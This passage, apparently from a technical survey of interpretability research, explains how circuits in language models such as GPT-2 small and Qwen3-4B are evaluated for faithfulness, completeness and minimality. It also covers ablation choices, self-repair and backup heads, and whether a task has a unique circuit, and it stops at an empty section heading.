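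The IOI circuit's score instead rose when Miller and colleagues ablated the extra edges too, so those edges seem to have lowered the logit difference on balance. Adding or subtracting a fixed amount afterwards can't correct for keeping the extra edges, so a circuit made of edges needs a test that ablates edges. Miller and colleagues also recommend that the test specify token positions if the circuit does.

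### A circuit for in-context learning

Gao and Gao (2026), in *A Circuit for In-Context Learning*, tested a much larger circuit in Qwen3-4B-Base, which has four billion parameters and 1,152 attention heads. Each prompt lists sentences with arbitrary labels, such as "foo" after pleasant sentences and "bar" after unpleasant ones, and ends with a new sentence for the model to label. In their account, some heads store the class of each sentence at its label, and others retrieve the labels whose class matches the new sentence. Other heads, which they call brakes, work against the most recent label.

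They measured performance by the margin, which is the log-probability of the right label minus that of the wrong one. For one-token labels, this equals the logit difference. To test the circuit, they kept its heads and the late MLP blocks and replaced the output of every other head, but only at the final position, where the model gives its answer. The model ran intact at all earlier positions, so the test covers how it retrieves a label but not how it stores the labels.

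Whether the test worked depended on the values used to replace the outputs of heads outside the circuit. When Gao and Gao used average outputs over ordinary text, the circuit's margin on prompts with rare words as labels fell from 1.13 to −0.79. The margin was −0.83 with a random set of heads and −0.82 with no heads, so the test couldn't distinguish the circuit from either. The ordinary-text averages were 2.5 times as far from the heads' own outputs as averages over the task's prompts were, and using them to replace the outputs of about a thousand heads gave the later layers unfamiliar inputs.

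Gao and Gao got useful results by taking the replacement values from prompts for the same task with the same two labels. The labels had to match because the dataset contained each prompt with two different pairs of labels. Gao and Gao report mixing the pairs in an early version of the test, a mistake that could move the results by up to 1 in either direction.

The next table gives the margins when the replacement values came from individual matching prompts, calculated from the published differences from the intact model.

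| Heads kept at the final position | "foo" and "bar" | "zorp" and "quil" |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.55 | 1.14 |
| 79 in the circuit | 0.27 | 0.67 |
| Random set of about 79 | −0.10 | 0.16 |
| None | −0.14 | 0.19 |
| 189 in the enlarged circuit | 1.44 | 2.40 |
| Random set, for comparison with the 189 | −0.09 | 0.16 |

Gao and Gao say that the 79 heads keep about 60% of the margin with both types of label, but the table shows 59% for "zorp" and "quil" and only 49% for "foo" and "bar". With both types, the circuit did much better than random heads from the same layers, which did no better than keeping no heads.

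The enlarged circuit adds 110 heads that Gao and Gao identified when the labels were meaningful words, such as "animal" and "food". It recovers 262% of the margin with one type of label and 211% with the other.

### What a score above 100% means

A circuit may favour the right answer more strongly than the full model does because the ablated parts normally work against that answer. Gao and Gao found that removing the remaining heads in the later layers raised the margin, and concluded that these heads lower it on balance. The replacement values themselves are unlikely to have pushed towards the right answer here, because the same kind of replacement gave margins near zero when the researchers ablated every head.

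Gao and Gao conclude that the enlarged circuit is complete within the layers where the mechanism operates. Their result shows that its 189 heads are enough to retrieve the right label, but they reproduce the model less closely than the smaller circuit of 79 heads. The smaller circuit's margins differ from the intact model's by 0.28 and 0.47, while the larger circuit's differ by 0.89 and 1.26. If the aim is to explain the model's predictions, including their uncertainty, a circuit that scores 130% is as far off as one that scores 70%.

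### Random circuits and hypothesis tests

Comparing a circuit with random circuits is a stronger or weaker test depending on how researchers choose the random ones. *Many Circuits, One Mechanism* compared each ACDC circuit with 100 random sets of the same number of edges, and the ACDC circuit beat all of them. This test is easy to pass because the random edges did not have to connect, and a set with no complete path from the input to the output can't carry information between them.

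Shi, Beltran-Velez and colleagues (2024), in *Hypothesis Testing the Circuit Hypothesis in LLMs*, built random circuits by adding complete paths until each circuit reached a chosen size. They tested whether a proposed circuit is more faithful than at least 90% of such random circuits. With 100 random circuits and a 5% significance level, the proposed circuit passes if it is more faithful than at least 96 of them.

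The IOI and Greater-Than circuits passed even when the random circuits were 90% the size of the whole model. A random circuit that large would almost certainly lack some of the IOI circuit's edges, so the result suggests that those particular edges matter and that the IOI circuit's score isn't due to its size.

Shi and colleagues also devised three stricter tests:

- **Equivalence:** the circuit and the full model should be about equally likely to have the higher score on a random prompt. The test allows the circuit to win on between 40% and 60% of prompts.
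- **Independence:** after researchers ablate the circuit, the remaining model's scores should have no statistical relationship with the full model's scores on the same prompts.
- **Minimality:** removing any edge from the circuit should change its score more than removing an edge from a random path that the researchers have added to it.

They applied these tests to six circuits, two of them in compiled Tracr models:

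| Circuit | Equivalence | Independence | Minimality |
|---|---|---|---|
| Both compiled models | pass | pass | pass |
| Repeated sequences (induction) | fail | pass | pass |
| Python documentation | fail | fail | pass |
| IOI | fail | fail | fail |
| Greater-Than | fail | fail | fail |

The two circuits from GPT-2 small fail every test, while those from smaller transformers do somewhat better. Shi and colleagues could remove about 20% of the edges in the IOI circuit and about half of those in the Greater-Than circuit with little effect on faithfulness.

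Equivalence is a strange standard, though, because it depends only on which score is higher, not on the size of the difference. Circuit A in the earlier example would pass if half of the prompts were like prompt 1 and half like prompt 2, even though its score is far from the model's on both. A circuit that scored 0.01 below the model on every prompt would fail. Passing the equivalence or independence test also means only that the test found no significant departure from the ideal, and Shi and colleagues didn't measure how often the tests would miss a real departure.

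They also ablated the circuits themselves. For all four circuits from trained models, this did more damage than ablating random circuits of the same size, when the random circuits came from outside the proposed one. But for IOI and Greater-Than, ablating the entire model with counterfactual values did less damage than ablating the circuit alone, which didn't happen with zero ablation. The reason may be that a fully ablated model processes one consistent counterfactual prompt, while ablating only the circuit mixes information from two prompts. Whatever the cause, a large drop in performance after ablating a circuit isn't enough to show that the circuit is right.

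### Worst-case prompts

A circuit that is accurate on average may still fail badly on some prompts. To look for such failures, uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso (*Adversarial Circuit Evaluation*, 2024) tested circuits for three tasks. For each task, they paired all 1,000 clean prompts with all 1,000 counterfactual prompts, then measured the KL divergence between the full model's output and the circuit's on each of the million pairs.

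| Circuit | Average | 99th percentile | Worst pair |
|---|---|---|---|
| IOI | 5.15 | 9.25 | 14.64 |
| Python documentation | 3.91 | 8.03 | 12.07 |
| Greater-Than | 2.09 | 4.23 | 5.31 |

The circuit did worst on the IOI prompt "Then, Tiffany and Sean went to the house. Sean gave a basketball to". The full model confidently predicted "Tiffany". The circuit's top three predictions were "them", "the" and "Daniel", a name from the counterfactual prompt. The divergence of 14.64 means that the circuit gave "Tiffany" a probability of less than one in a million.

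Six of the ten worst IOI pairs involved a kiss or a necklace, and uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest that romantic objects activate parts of the model outside the circuit. But in all ten pairs, the right answer was a typically female name and the counterfactual prompt contained only typically male names, so information about gender might also explain some of these failures.

Their test is harsher than the usual one because they paired the prompts freely, so the counterfactual prompt could differ in object and place as well as names. Some extreme results may come from an unusually disruptive replacement rather than a missing part of the circuit. For example, seven of the ten worst pairs for Python documentation used the same counterfactual prompt. When they kept the object and place fixed, the IOI circuit did better on average, but its worst result was still more than 15 standard deviations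 above the mean.

The Greater-Than circuit did much better. Its worst pairs combined a late year, such as 1694, with a counterfactual year ending in 01, which allows almost any later year. Even on these pairs, the circuit's most likely answer matched the model's.

A random sample can put an upper limit on how often bad results occur, but it cannot establish the worst possible result. If researchers draw 1,049 independent pairs, then with 95% probability, at most 1% of all pairs have a divergence above the sixth-largest in the sample. The million pairs above are not independent, because each prompt appears in a thousand of them, so uit de Bos and Garriga-Alonso suggest treating them as 1,000 samples when calculating such limits.

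### Testing the explanation with causal scrubbing

These tests check which components belong to a circuit, but not whether researchers have correctly described what each component does. Redwood Research developed causal scrubbing to test both. Researchers state what information each component carries, then replace its value with one from another prompt on which that information is the same. If the description is right, the output should not change. In an example from Miller and colleagues, a component only detects whether its input is even, so researchers should be able to replace its value on one even input with its value on any other.

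The S-inhibition heads in the IOI circuit pass on more than the position of the repeated name, so a description that mentions only position would be incomplete. If they passed on only position, replacing their outputs with those from a prompt with a different name in the same position would have no effect. But Wang and colleagues found that changing the name alone lowers the logit difference.

Full causal scrubbing makes such replacements separately along every path through the model, inside and outside the circuit, and there are often too many paths for this to be practical. Path patching, as Wang and colleagues used it, is a simpler related method that tests whether a connection matters without requiring a description of what that connection carries.

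### What to report with a score

Others can reproduce a faithfulness score only if the researchers state all six ablation choices, the prompts, and the formula. The table shows what they would need to state for the 87% score.

| Detail | IOI circuit |
|---|---|
| Parts ablated | every head, except circuit heads at the positions where they act |
| Parts left intact | all MLP blocks |
| Replacement value | mean at each token position |
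| Source of that value | prompts with three unrelated names, about seven per template |
| Test prompts | 15 templates, with both name orders |
| Measure | logit difference |
| Formula | circuit's average divided by the full model's average |

Miller and colleagues also encourage researchers to report the worst case as well as the average. A median and a high percentile would show how much the score varies between prompts. Researchers who compare the circuit with random circuits need to say how many random circuits they drew, how large those were, and whether those matched the circuit's layers and formed complete paths. They should also say whether they scored the circuit on prompts that weren't used to find it. Gao and Gao, for example, chose their groups of heads on one set of prompts and confirmed the effects on another, which guards against choosing heads that mattered only by chance in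 the first set.

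## Completeness, minimality and backup components

A faithful circuit can still leave out components that the model uses for the task and include components that contribute nothing. Wang and colleagues noticed the first problem when they found the backup name movers, so they also tested the IOI circuit for completeness and minimality.

### The two criteria

Let $K$ be a set of components from the circuit $C$, and write $C \setminus K$ and $M \setminus K$ for the circuit and the full model with $K$ ablated. As before, $F$ is the average logit difference. The circuit is complete if

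$$|F(C \setminus K) - F(M \setminus K)|$$

is small for every possible $K$. In other words, the circuit and the model must keep behaving alike whichever parts of the circuit researchers remove from both. If $K$ is empty, the formula gives the faithfulness gap, so every complete circuit is also faithful.

The circuit is minimal if each of its components matters in at least one situation. For each component $v$, there must be a set $K$ of other components in the circuit for which

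$$|F(C \setminus (K \cup \{v\})) - F(C \setminus K)|$$

is large. A component can therefore make no difference to the whole circuit and still pass, as long as it matters once $K$ is gone.

Suppose a model has two separate routes to the answer, and either is enough. A circuit containing only the first route is faithful but not complete. If researchers ablate that route, the circuit can no longer answer, while the full model still answers through the second route. A circuit containing both routes is complete. It is also minimal, because each route matters once the other is ablated. Adding a head with no effect on the task would leave the circuit faithful and complete, but no longer minimal.

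Other researchers call a circuit minimal if no smaller part of it is faithful. The circuit with both routes fails this test because either route alone is faithful. The two definitions therefore differ on whether a circuit should include backups.

### How the IOI circuit scored

The 26 heads form about 67 million subsets, too many to test, so Wang and colleagues tried random sets, whole classes of heads, and sets built by a greedy search, which added one part at a time to make the difference between the circuit and the model as large as possible. The random sets and whole classes gave small differences. The greedy search found differences of up to 3.09, compared with the intact model's logit difference of 3.56. Its sets mixed heads from several classes, and Wang and colleagues did not settle how to interpret them.

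For comparison, they tested a simpler circuit of 13 heads, with no backup or negative name movers. Its faithfulness gap was only 0.1, compared with 0.46 for the full circuit, so it looked better on faithfulness alone. But removing random sets or whole classes of heads from both the model and the simpler circuit was enough to show that the circuit was incomplete, because the model then did much better. The full circuit of 26 heads is therefore more complete, but the greedy search, the hardest test, found similarly large differences for both circuits, so neither is fully complete.

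For minimality, the researchers found a set $K$ for every head such that removing the head changed the logit difference by at least 1% of the full model's. This threshold is low, and they could choose the most favourable $K$ for each head. The circuit failed the stricter minimality test that Shi and colleagues used.

### Two components, ablated and restored

Whether a search finds both routes depends on how the routes combine. Suppose components A and B each equal 1 on the clean prompt and 0 on the counterfactual prompt. The table shows how much the output changes when researchers ablate components in the clean run or restore their clean values in the counterfactual run. In the last row, B is instead a backup that stays at 0 while A works and rises to 1 on the clean prompt only if A is missing.

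| Output | Ablate A | Ablate B | Ablate both | Restore A | Restore B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Larger of A and B (OR) | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | +1 |
| Smaller of A and B (AND) | −1 | −1 | −1 | 0 | 0 |
| A + B (ADDER) | −1 | −1 | −2 | +1 | +1 |
| A + B, with B a dormant backup | 0 | 0 | −1 | +1 | 0 |

The first two rows show the same pattern as Heimersheim and Nanda's examples. Ablating one component at a time misses both halves of an OR and finds both halves of an AND, while restoring does the reverse. ACDC would drop whichever half of the OR it tested first and keep the other.

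*Rethinking Circuit Completeness in Language Models* (2025) extends this to whole circuits, which it treats as combinations of OR, AND and ADDER gates. It proves that ablation and restoration both recover complete ADDER gates, but only ablation recovers complete AND gates and only restoration recovers complete OR gates, so researchers need both tests. The smallest faithful circuit contains every edge of the AND and ADDER gates but only one edge from each OR gate, so a search for small faithful circuits tends to discard alternatives that the model has.

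The paper also says that the smallest complete circuit needs only one edge from each AND gate. This fits the requirement that ablating the circuit should destroy the behaviour. Completeness in Wang and colleagues' sense is stronger, and this circuit can't meet it because half of an AND gate can't do the task.

Using both tests still doesn't find the dormant backup in the last row. Restoring B has no effect because its clean value is 0, the same as its counterfactual value. B matters only when A is removed and the prompt is otherwise clean, and neither single test creates that state.

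### Early reports of self-repair

Researchers use the term self-repair when other components make up for the loss of an ablated one. Wang and colleagues suspected that self-repair came from training with dropout, but *The Hydra Effect* reported in 2023 that one layer could compensate for the loss of another even in models trained without it. The paper also found that late MLP blocks tend to lower the score of the model's top prediction.

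Rushing and Nanda (2024), in *Explorations of Self-Repair in Language Models*, attributed part of self-repair to normalisation, which rescales the residual stream to a standard size before the model computes its logits. If an ablation shrinks the stream by a fifth, this rescaling increases the surviving heads' contributions to the logits by a quarter, although their outputs haven't changed. They attributed another part to a small number of MLP neurons that normally counteract an earlier head and do so less when it is ablated. They concluded that self-repair is noisy and unlikely to have a single mechanism.

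### Conditional co-ablation

Gong and colleagues use self-repair to find backup components. Their method, conditional co-ablation, starts from a set of components $S$ already known to be important, such as the three name movers. It then measures how much more important each other component becomes when $S$ is ablated.

Let $z_0$ be the full model's logits, $z_u$ the logits with component $u$ ablated, $z_S$ the logits with $S$ ablated, and $z_{S,u}$ the logits with both ablated. The score is

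$$\text{score}_u(S) = \mathcal{E}(z_S - z_{S,u}) - \mathcal{E}(z_0 - z_u) .$$

The first term is the effect of ablating $u$ after removing $S$, and the second is its effect in the intact model. The function $\mathcal{E}$ measures the size of a change $v$ in the logits:

$$\mathcal{E}(v) = \mathbb{E}_X \sum_t p_0(t)\,(v_t - \bar{v})^2, \qquad \bar{v} = \sum_t p_0(t)\, v_t ,$$

where $p_0$ gives the full model's probabilities. This is the variance of the change across the vocabulary, with more weight on tokens the model considers likely. Subtracting $\bar{v}$ removes any shift that is the same for every token, because such a shift leaves the probabilities as they were.

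A dormant backup gets a high score because it has little effect at first and a large one later. A component whose effect stays the same scores zero, whether it is important or irrelevant.

Gong and colleagues prove that no score based only on a component's activation, gradient and individual ablation effect in the intact model can always separate a dormant backup from an irrelevant component. They also show that the change in $u$'s effect on the logits is the sum of all its interactions with members of $S$. If $S$ contains three name movers, these are three interactions with single name movers, three with pairs, and one with all three. The method measures the total without measuring each interaction separately.

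### Finding the backup name movers

On Gong and colleagues' IOI prompts, the full model had a logit difference of 2.57, and ablating the three name movers lowered it by only 0.28. Ablating the eight backups as well lowered the logit difference by 1.9 times the sum of the effects of ablating each head individually.

They then ranked the other 141 heads and checked whether the eight backups came near the top. ROC-AUC is the chance that a randomly chosen backup ranks above a randomly chosen non-backup head, so 0.5 means the ranking is no better than random.

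| Score | Model state | ROC-AUC |
|---|---|---|
| EAP-IG | intact | 0.581 |
| Ablating one head | intact | 0.603 |
| Attribution patching | intact | 0.650 |
| AtP\* | intact | 0.665 |
| Ablating one head | name movers removed | 0.758 |
| Conditional co-ablation | both states compared | 0.941 |

Comparing the two states matters more than how researchers measure the effects. Gong and colleagues got an ROC-AUC of 0.938 when they compared AtP\* scores from the two states. The choice of $S$ matters too. They searched 5,000 random sets of three heads for those that were at similar depths to the name movers and did about as much damage when removed. Using the 16 best matches in place of the name movers gave an average ROC-AUC of only 0.40, so the result doesn't come from just disturbing the model. Normalisation doesn't explain it either, because the score rose to 0.983 when they held the normalisation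 fixed.

With only eight backups among 141 heads, a handful of wrong heads near the top of the ranking barely lowers ROC-AUC, so a score of 0.941 doesn't mean that the top eight heads are the eight backups. Average precision, which is more sensitive to such errors, was 0.557, compared with 0.098 for AtP\*. The list of eight is also imperfect, because Wang and colleagues chose the cut-off arbitrarily.

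A better test is whether the selected heads carry out the repair. Gong and colleagues removed the name movers and held the top eight heads at the values they had in the intact model, which prevented them from responding. The logit difference fell by a further 0.90. Holding the eight known backups fixed instead lowered it by 0.57, and holding eight random heads fixed lowered it by 0.27 on average, with wide variation. The method therefore seems to find heads that help with the repair, including some not on the original list.

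### Filling the gap in the circuit

Gong and colleagues next added the top eight heads to a circuit without backups. They measured its incompleteness by removing the name movers from both the circuit and the full model and comparing how much the logit difference fell in each. This test is narrower than Wang and colleagues' because it uses only one set $K$ and compares changes rather than final values.

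| Circuit | Incompleteness |
|---|---|
| Without backups | 0.47 |
| With eight random heads added | 0.50 |
| With the documented backups | 0.30 |
| With the top eight from conditional co-ablation | 0.24 |
| With the eight largest effects after removing the name movers | 0.18 |

The simpler score in the last row does best, although it is much worse at identifying the known backups. Gong and colleagues reply that it picks heads with large effects in general, and that ablating these heads reproduces the effect of ablating the real backups less closely than ablating the heads conditional co-ablation picks. The logit difference was off by 1.71 for the simpler score and 0.99 for conditional co-ablation. But it was off by only 1.24 for random heads, so conditional co-ablation's match isn't especially close. Its lead over random heads was clearer when they compared the whole output distribution,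 with a KL divergence of 0.17 against 0.47.

The evidence beyond IOI is encouraging but weaker. In 12 tests covering four kinds of head, the score's rank correlation with measured repair was positive in 11 but averaged only 0.12. In all eight other models, adding the induction heads that the method chose improved an incomplete circuit more than adding random heads did. In five of the eight, it also improved the circuit more than adding the model's next-strongest induction heads. The method also needs a known set $S$ to start from, so it can't find a circuit from scratch.

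### Is it repair, or the end of opposition?

Ahmad, Seth and Sankarapu (2026), in *Every Ablation Is a Dose*, question whether other components take over after an ablation. Suppose a head lowers the right answer's logit in proportion to how strongly earlier heads raise it, and normally lowers it by 0.8. If researchers ablate the earlier heads, this head stops lowering the logit, which ends up 0.8 higher than they expected. This looks like repair, but the head has only stopped opposing the earlier heads' signal. Ahmad and colleagues call such a component a counterweight and argue that it follows the same rule before and after the ablation.

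A single ablation can't distinguish a counterweight from a component that switches on in an emergency, so they vary the strength of the signal gradually. Take a clean prompt and a partner prompt with the opposite answer. Let $m$ be the midpoint between the earlier component's values on the two prompts, and let $\Delta$ be the partner's value minus the clean one. Any replacement value $v$ then corresponds to a dose

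$$\lambda(v) = \frac{2(m - v)}{\Delta} .$$

The clean value has a dose of 1, the midpoint 0 and the partner's value −1. In the earlier worked example, a component's value is 9 on half of the prompts and 11 on the rest, so the midpoint is 10. Mean ablation gives a dose of 0, and resample ablation gives 1 or −1 at random. Zero ablation gives a dose of 10 where the value is 9 and −10 where it is 11, so it magnifies the signal tenfold on all of the prompts and also reverses it on half of them.

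At each dose, Ahmad and colleagues measure how much a later component $r$ contributes to the right answer. They replace its value with its value on the partner prompt, where the earlier component has received the mirror-image dose, and record how far the model's preference for the right answer falls. Their claim is that for doses between −1 and 1,

$$E_r(\lambda) = \text{own}_r + \gamma_r \lambda .$$

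A component that switched on only after the signal was lost would give a flat line followed by a sudden rise. A straight line means the component responds in proportion to the signal throughout. The slope $\gamma_r$ is negative for a counterweight and positive for what they call a relay, which passes the signal on.

### Testing the straight line

In their main test, Ahmad and colleagues had four models of seven to nine billion parameters judge statements true or false. In each model, one or two neurons accounted for 53–57% of the effect on the verdict. They altered these neurons and measured 81 later components, chosen because their weights promote or suppress words related to truth. Of these components, 68 had a slope reliably different from zero, and 52 of the 68 were counterweights. Lines fitted at doses of 1, 0 and −1 explained 65–91% of the variation at doses of ½ and −½, depending on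 the model.

They repeated the test on IOI in GPT-2 small by altering name movers 9.6 and 9.9. Of the ten circuit heads in later layers, seven followed a straight line, all with negative slopes. Negative name mover 10.7 had the steepest slope, at −0.89, and the next steepest was −0.13. The other negative name mover, 11.10, followed a curve that became nearly straight when they altered 10.7 together with the name movers. Head 11.10 had apparently been responding to the name movers largely through 10.7.

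The account fits the negative name movers well. They suppress whichever name the model favours, so they have less to suppress when the name movers are gone. It fits the backups less well. Of the eight on Wang and colleagues' list, four followed the line and two didn't measurably respond. The other two are in the same layer as the altered heads, so the intervention couldn't affect them.

A negative slope shows only that a head's contribution rises as the name movers' signal falls. A backup should behave this way too, so the slope doesn't show that the head was originally opposing the answer. Gong and colleagues found that the documented backups together added 0.57 directly to the logit difference in the intact model and 1.68 after the name movers were removed. By this measure, the backups were already helping in the intact model. The measure leaves out their effects through later heads, so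 it doesn't settle the question, but the result is hard to explain only by heads ceasing to oppose the answer.

Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that they can't rule out components that stay inactive until an ablation. They also report that a quadratic curve predicted the extra doses considerably better than their straight line, though it barely changed the slopes, and that the line fails beyond a dose of −1. On 40% of prompt pairs, mean ablation of head 9.6 gives a dose outside the range from −1 to 1, where they fitted the line. On IOI, the results depend heavily on the measurement at the clean dose. Without it, two of the later heads no longer pass, and an earlier head that the intervention can't affect passes.

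Some apparent self-repair probably occurs because components that already opposed a name mover's output oppose it less once it is ablated, and some backups respond gradually instead of switching on. In either case, ablating a name mover alone understates how much it contributes in a normal run.

### Training a model to have a smaller circuit

Exact tests of minimality soon become impossible as circuits grow. A circuit of 13 edges has 8,192 subsets, while one of 400 edges has a number of subsets with 121 digits. Senthil Kumar (2026), in *Circuit Condensation*, gets round this by training the model further so that a smaller circuit is enough:

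1. Start with every edge in the circuit, and rank the edges with EAP-IG.
2. Ablate the lowest-ranked 30%, using counterfactual values.
3. Train a low-rank adapter, a small set of extra weights, to reproduce the original model's output through the remaining edges. Leave the original weights alone.
4. Accept the cut if accuracy on the task falls by no more than 5 percentage points and predictions on other text get no more than 5% worse, measured by perplexity. Otherwise, undo it and try a smaller cut.
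5. Repeat until no further cut passes.

Across four tasks and eight models with up to four billion parameters, the resulting circuits were smaller than EAP-IG's in 30 of 32 cases, by a factor of 8.1 on average. The same search without the training gave larger circuits in 29 cases, so most of the reduction came from changing the model.

Senthil Kumar then ablated the edges of each circuit one at a time and counted how many of these ablations lowered accuracy by at least 5 points. For the 19 circuits with 13 or fewer edges, Senthil Kumar also tested every subset of edges to see whether a smaller part of the circuit was faithful too.

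| Task | Edges that matter individually, median | Circuits with no smaller faithful subset |
|---|---|---|
| IOI | 15% | 2 of 7 |
| Repeated sequences (induction) | 12% | 6 of 6 |
| Python documentation | 3% | 3 of 6 |
| Subject–verb agreement | 4% | none small enough to test |

Eight of the 19 circuits contained a smaller faithful one. Seven of these had one to three unnecessary edges, and the eighth had 12 edges when three were enough. Judging by the published circuit sizes, 17 of the 19 came from two Gemma models, so the proportion may differ in other models. The comparable EAP-IG circuits were all too large to search, and in the median EAP-IG circuit no edge mattered individually.

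An edge can matter even if removing it alone has little effect, as the OR case shows. Senthil Kumar also ablated pairs of edges in 48 circuits and found interactions in every one. In 87% of the strong interactions, removing both edges did less damage than the sum of the damage from removing each alone, as with an AND gate. With an OR gate, removing both does more damage than that sum. Training a model to use as few edges as possible may have removed many of the alternative paths, but the same pattern can arise when one ablation destroys most of the model's performance and leaves little for the second to damage.

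The 24-head IOI circuit in GPT-2 small includes all three name movers but lacks nine of the 26 heads in Wang and colleagues' circuit. Three of the missing heads are backups, and by Wang and colleagues' standard, dropping working backups makes a circuit less complete. Senthil Kumar describes the smaller circuit as a sufficient part of the published mechanism rather than a reconstruction of it.

The circuit also belongs to the adapted model, in which the original weights stay fixed but the adapter can reroute the computation. The circuits chose the same answer as the original model on a median of 96.5% of prompts, and EAP-IG had already ranked nearly all their edges highly in the original model. Neither result proves that the original model computes the answer in the same way, so a circuit that is minimal in the adapted model may not be minimal in the original.

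### Why some condensed circuits fail under mean ablation

The method uses counterfactual ablation throughout, and some of its circuits fail completely when mean values replace the counterfactual ones. Senthil Kumar gives three examples from the Python documentation task:

| Model | Edges kept | Share of all edges | Accuracy with mean ablation |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-1B | 64 | 1.8% | 0% |
| Llama-3.2-3B | 512 | 2.5% | 0% |
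| Llama-3.2-1B | 512 | 5.7% | 92% |

Senthil Kumar suggests that circuits become more sensitive to the replacement value as researchers ablate more of the model. The three examples fit that pattern, but nobody has tested the cause. With 98% of the edges ablated, nearly all the inputs to the remaining components are replacement values, so small errors in them could add up.

The adapter may also have learned to rely on counterfactual inputs, since it trained with them in every ablated edge. That can't be the whole explanation, because circuits from the original models were similarly sensitive when they left out a comparable share of the edges. The zeros suggest that the mean values pushed the circuit towards wrong answers as well as removing information. Random guessing among the four possible names would be right 25% of the time, whereas a score of zero means that the circuit ranked a wrong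 name above the right one on every prompt.

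## Whether a task has a single circuit of its own

When researchers refer to "the circuit" for a task, they may be claiming up to three things: that the model has only one such circuit, that the same circuit works across the task's prompts, and that it is not shared with many other tasks. A circuit can pass a faithfulness test even if all three claims are false.

### Circuits that fit equally well

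In the OR example, the output is the larger of A and B, and both equal 1 on the clean prompt, so either component alone makes a faithful circuit. Preferring the smaller circuit doesn't decide between them because each has one component. Swapping the labels A and B leaves the model unchanged, so there is no principled reason to choose one over the other.

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) states this problem formally. Its title refers to a brain-imaging study in which standard statistics appeared to show a dead salmon responding to photographs of people. The paper treats an explanation as a way of answering questions about a model, such as what the model would output if a certain component were ablated. Researchers have to choose three things:

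- μ, the distribution of questions they want to answer;
- $\mathcal{E}$, the set of explanations they would accept, such as all subsets of edges;
- $D$, the measure of how wrong an answer is.

For a question $q$, let $q(M)$ be the correct answer for the model and $S_e(q)$ the answer implied by explanation $e$. The average error of the explanation is

$$L_\mu(e) = \mathbb{E}_{q \sim \mu}\, D\big(q(M),\, S_e(q)\big) .$$

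The problem is identifiable if exactly one explanation in $\mathcal{E}$ has the lowest average error, apart from differences that researchers have agreed to ignore. The next table applies this to the OR example. Each row except the last is a question about the output on the clean prompt, and the last row gives the average error.

| Question | Model | A only | B only | A and B |
|---|---|---|---|---|
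| Nothing ablated | 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| A ablated | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 |
| B ablated | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| Average error | – | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 |

If researchers ask only the first question, all three circuits are equally good, and preferring small circuits still leaves two. Asking all three questions leaves only the circuit with both components. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* reports the same outcome for its own example of a model with two sufficient pathways. Wang and colleagues' completeness test also uses questions of this kind, so besides checking for missing backups, it can rule out circuits that a faithfulness test can't tell apart.

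The paper's main remedy for redundant pathways is to ask more varied questions. If several explanations still fit equally well, it recommends reporting all of them instead of picking one. Asking fewer questions can't help, because an explanation that is correct on every question is also correct on any subset of them. More precise measurements can't help either if the explanations fit equally well. In a large model, though, nobody knows in advance which interventions would distinguish the explanations, especially if a pathway works only in some contexts.

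### Exhaustive counts in small networks

Researchers can examine every candidate circuit if the network is small enough. Méloux and colleagues (2025) did this in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once* for small MLPs trained on Boolean functions. According to *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*, they found several circuits with no error, several interpretations of each circuit, and several algorithms that matched each network. The number of valid explanations grew dramatically with network size. *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* adds that many incompatible circuits remained even after Méloux and colleagues required circuits to be both faithful and minimal.

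They also found explanations that fitted random networks, which have not learned to do anything. To guard against this, *The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* proposes running the same search on randomised copies of the model. If $n$ of $B$ copies give a circuit that scores at least as well as the one from the trained model, the p-value is

$$p = \frac{1 + n}{1 + B} .$$

With 20 copies, the lowest possible value is 1/21, or about 4.8%. This test checks whether the search would find an equally good circuit where there is no learned mechanism, whereas Shi and colleagues compared a circuit with random circuits from the same trained model. The test can't be used to choose between two good circuits in the trained model.

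### Nearly separate circuits in GPT-2

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, object that such networks are very simple and that a circuit in them is not the same thing as a circuit in a transformer's residual stream. They looked for alternative circuits in GPT-2 instead. Like Edge Pruning, their method learns which edges to keep, but it replaces the others with zeros. Once they had found a circuit $R$, they searched again with an extra penalty on reusing its edges:

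$$\lambda_o \, \frac{1}{|E|} \sum_{e \in R} \theta_e ,$$

where $|E|$ is the number of edges in the model and $\theta_e$ is the probability of keeping edge $e$. The search also favoured circuits whose removal stops the rest of the model from doing the task.

On IOI, the search found one circuit with 1,158 edges and another with 1,289. Both ranked the right name above the wrong one on every prompt, but they shared only 96 edges, or 4.1% of the distinct edges in the two circuits combined. Two random sets of these sizes would share about 46 of the model's 32,491 edges, so the overlap was about twice what chance would produce, although Chen and colleagues describe it as close to chance. Some edges may be hard to replace, since the circuits overlapped this much even though the search penalised overlap.

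When Chen and colleagues extended the search to 20 circuits, the total number of edges used kept growing and the number shared by all the circuits kept shrinking. They also found an IOI circuit with only three edges, and the search still found good circuits after they removed any one of the three.

These circuits need not work the way Wang and colleagues described. Even with one head of each type, that mechanism needs at least five edges: from the input to a duplicate-token head, from there to an S-inhibition head, from there to a name mover, from the input to the name mover, and from the name mover to the output. A circuit of three edges must use a shortcut. For example, a head that receives no information through its queries and keys attends equally to all the tokens so far. If it lowered the logit of every name it attended to, it would lower the repeated name's logit twice, leaving the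 other name with the higher logit. This circuit would need only two edges and would score well on choosing between two names, but it wouldn't explain how the full model makes the choice.

Chen and colleagues argue that their circuits differ from backup heads, which take over only after an ablation, because several mechanisms support the task at once during normal operation. Their own test of the remaining edges makes this less certain. After they removed the circuit with 1,158 edges, the rest of the model gave the right name a higher probability than the wrong one only 46% of the time, although it still contained 1,193 of the other circuit's 1,289 edges. The 96 shared edges may be essential to both circuits, or the remaining edges may interfere with the second circuit once the first is gone. The experiment shows that very different sets of edges can each do the task alone, but it is weaker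 evidence that the intact model uses both.

They also prove a theorem about when a task will have several faithful circuits with little overlap. It assumes that the model uses superposition, meaning that it represents more features than it has dimensions by letting features share directions. The intuition is that the number of possible subgraphs grows combinatorially with the model's depth and width. That growth alone doesn't imply that there are several faithful circuits, because the number of unfaithful subgraphs grows too. The theorem's relevance therefore depends on how well its assumptions describe trained models.

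### The same task with different words

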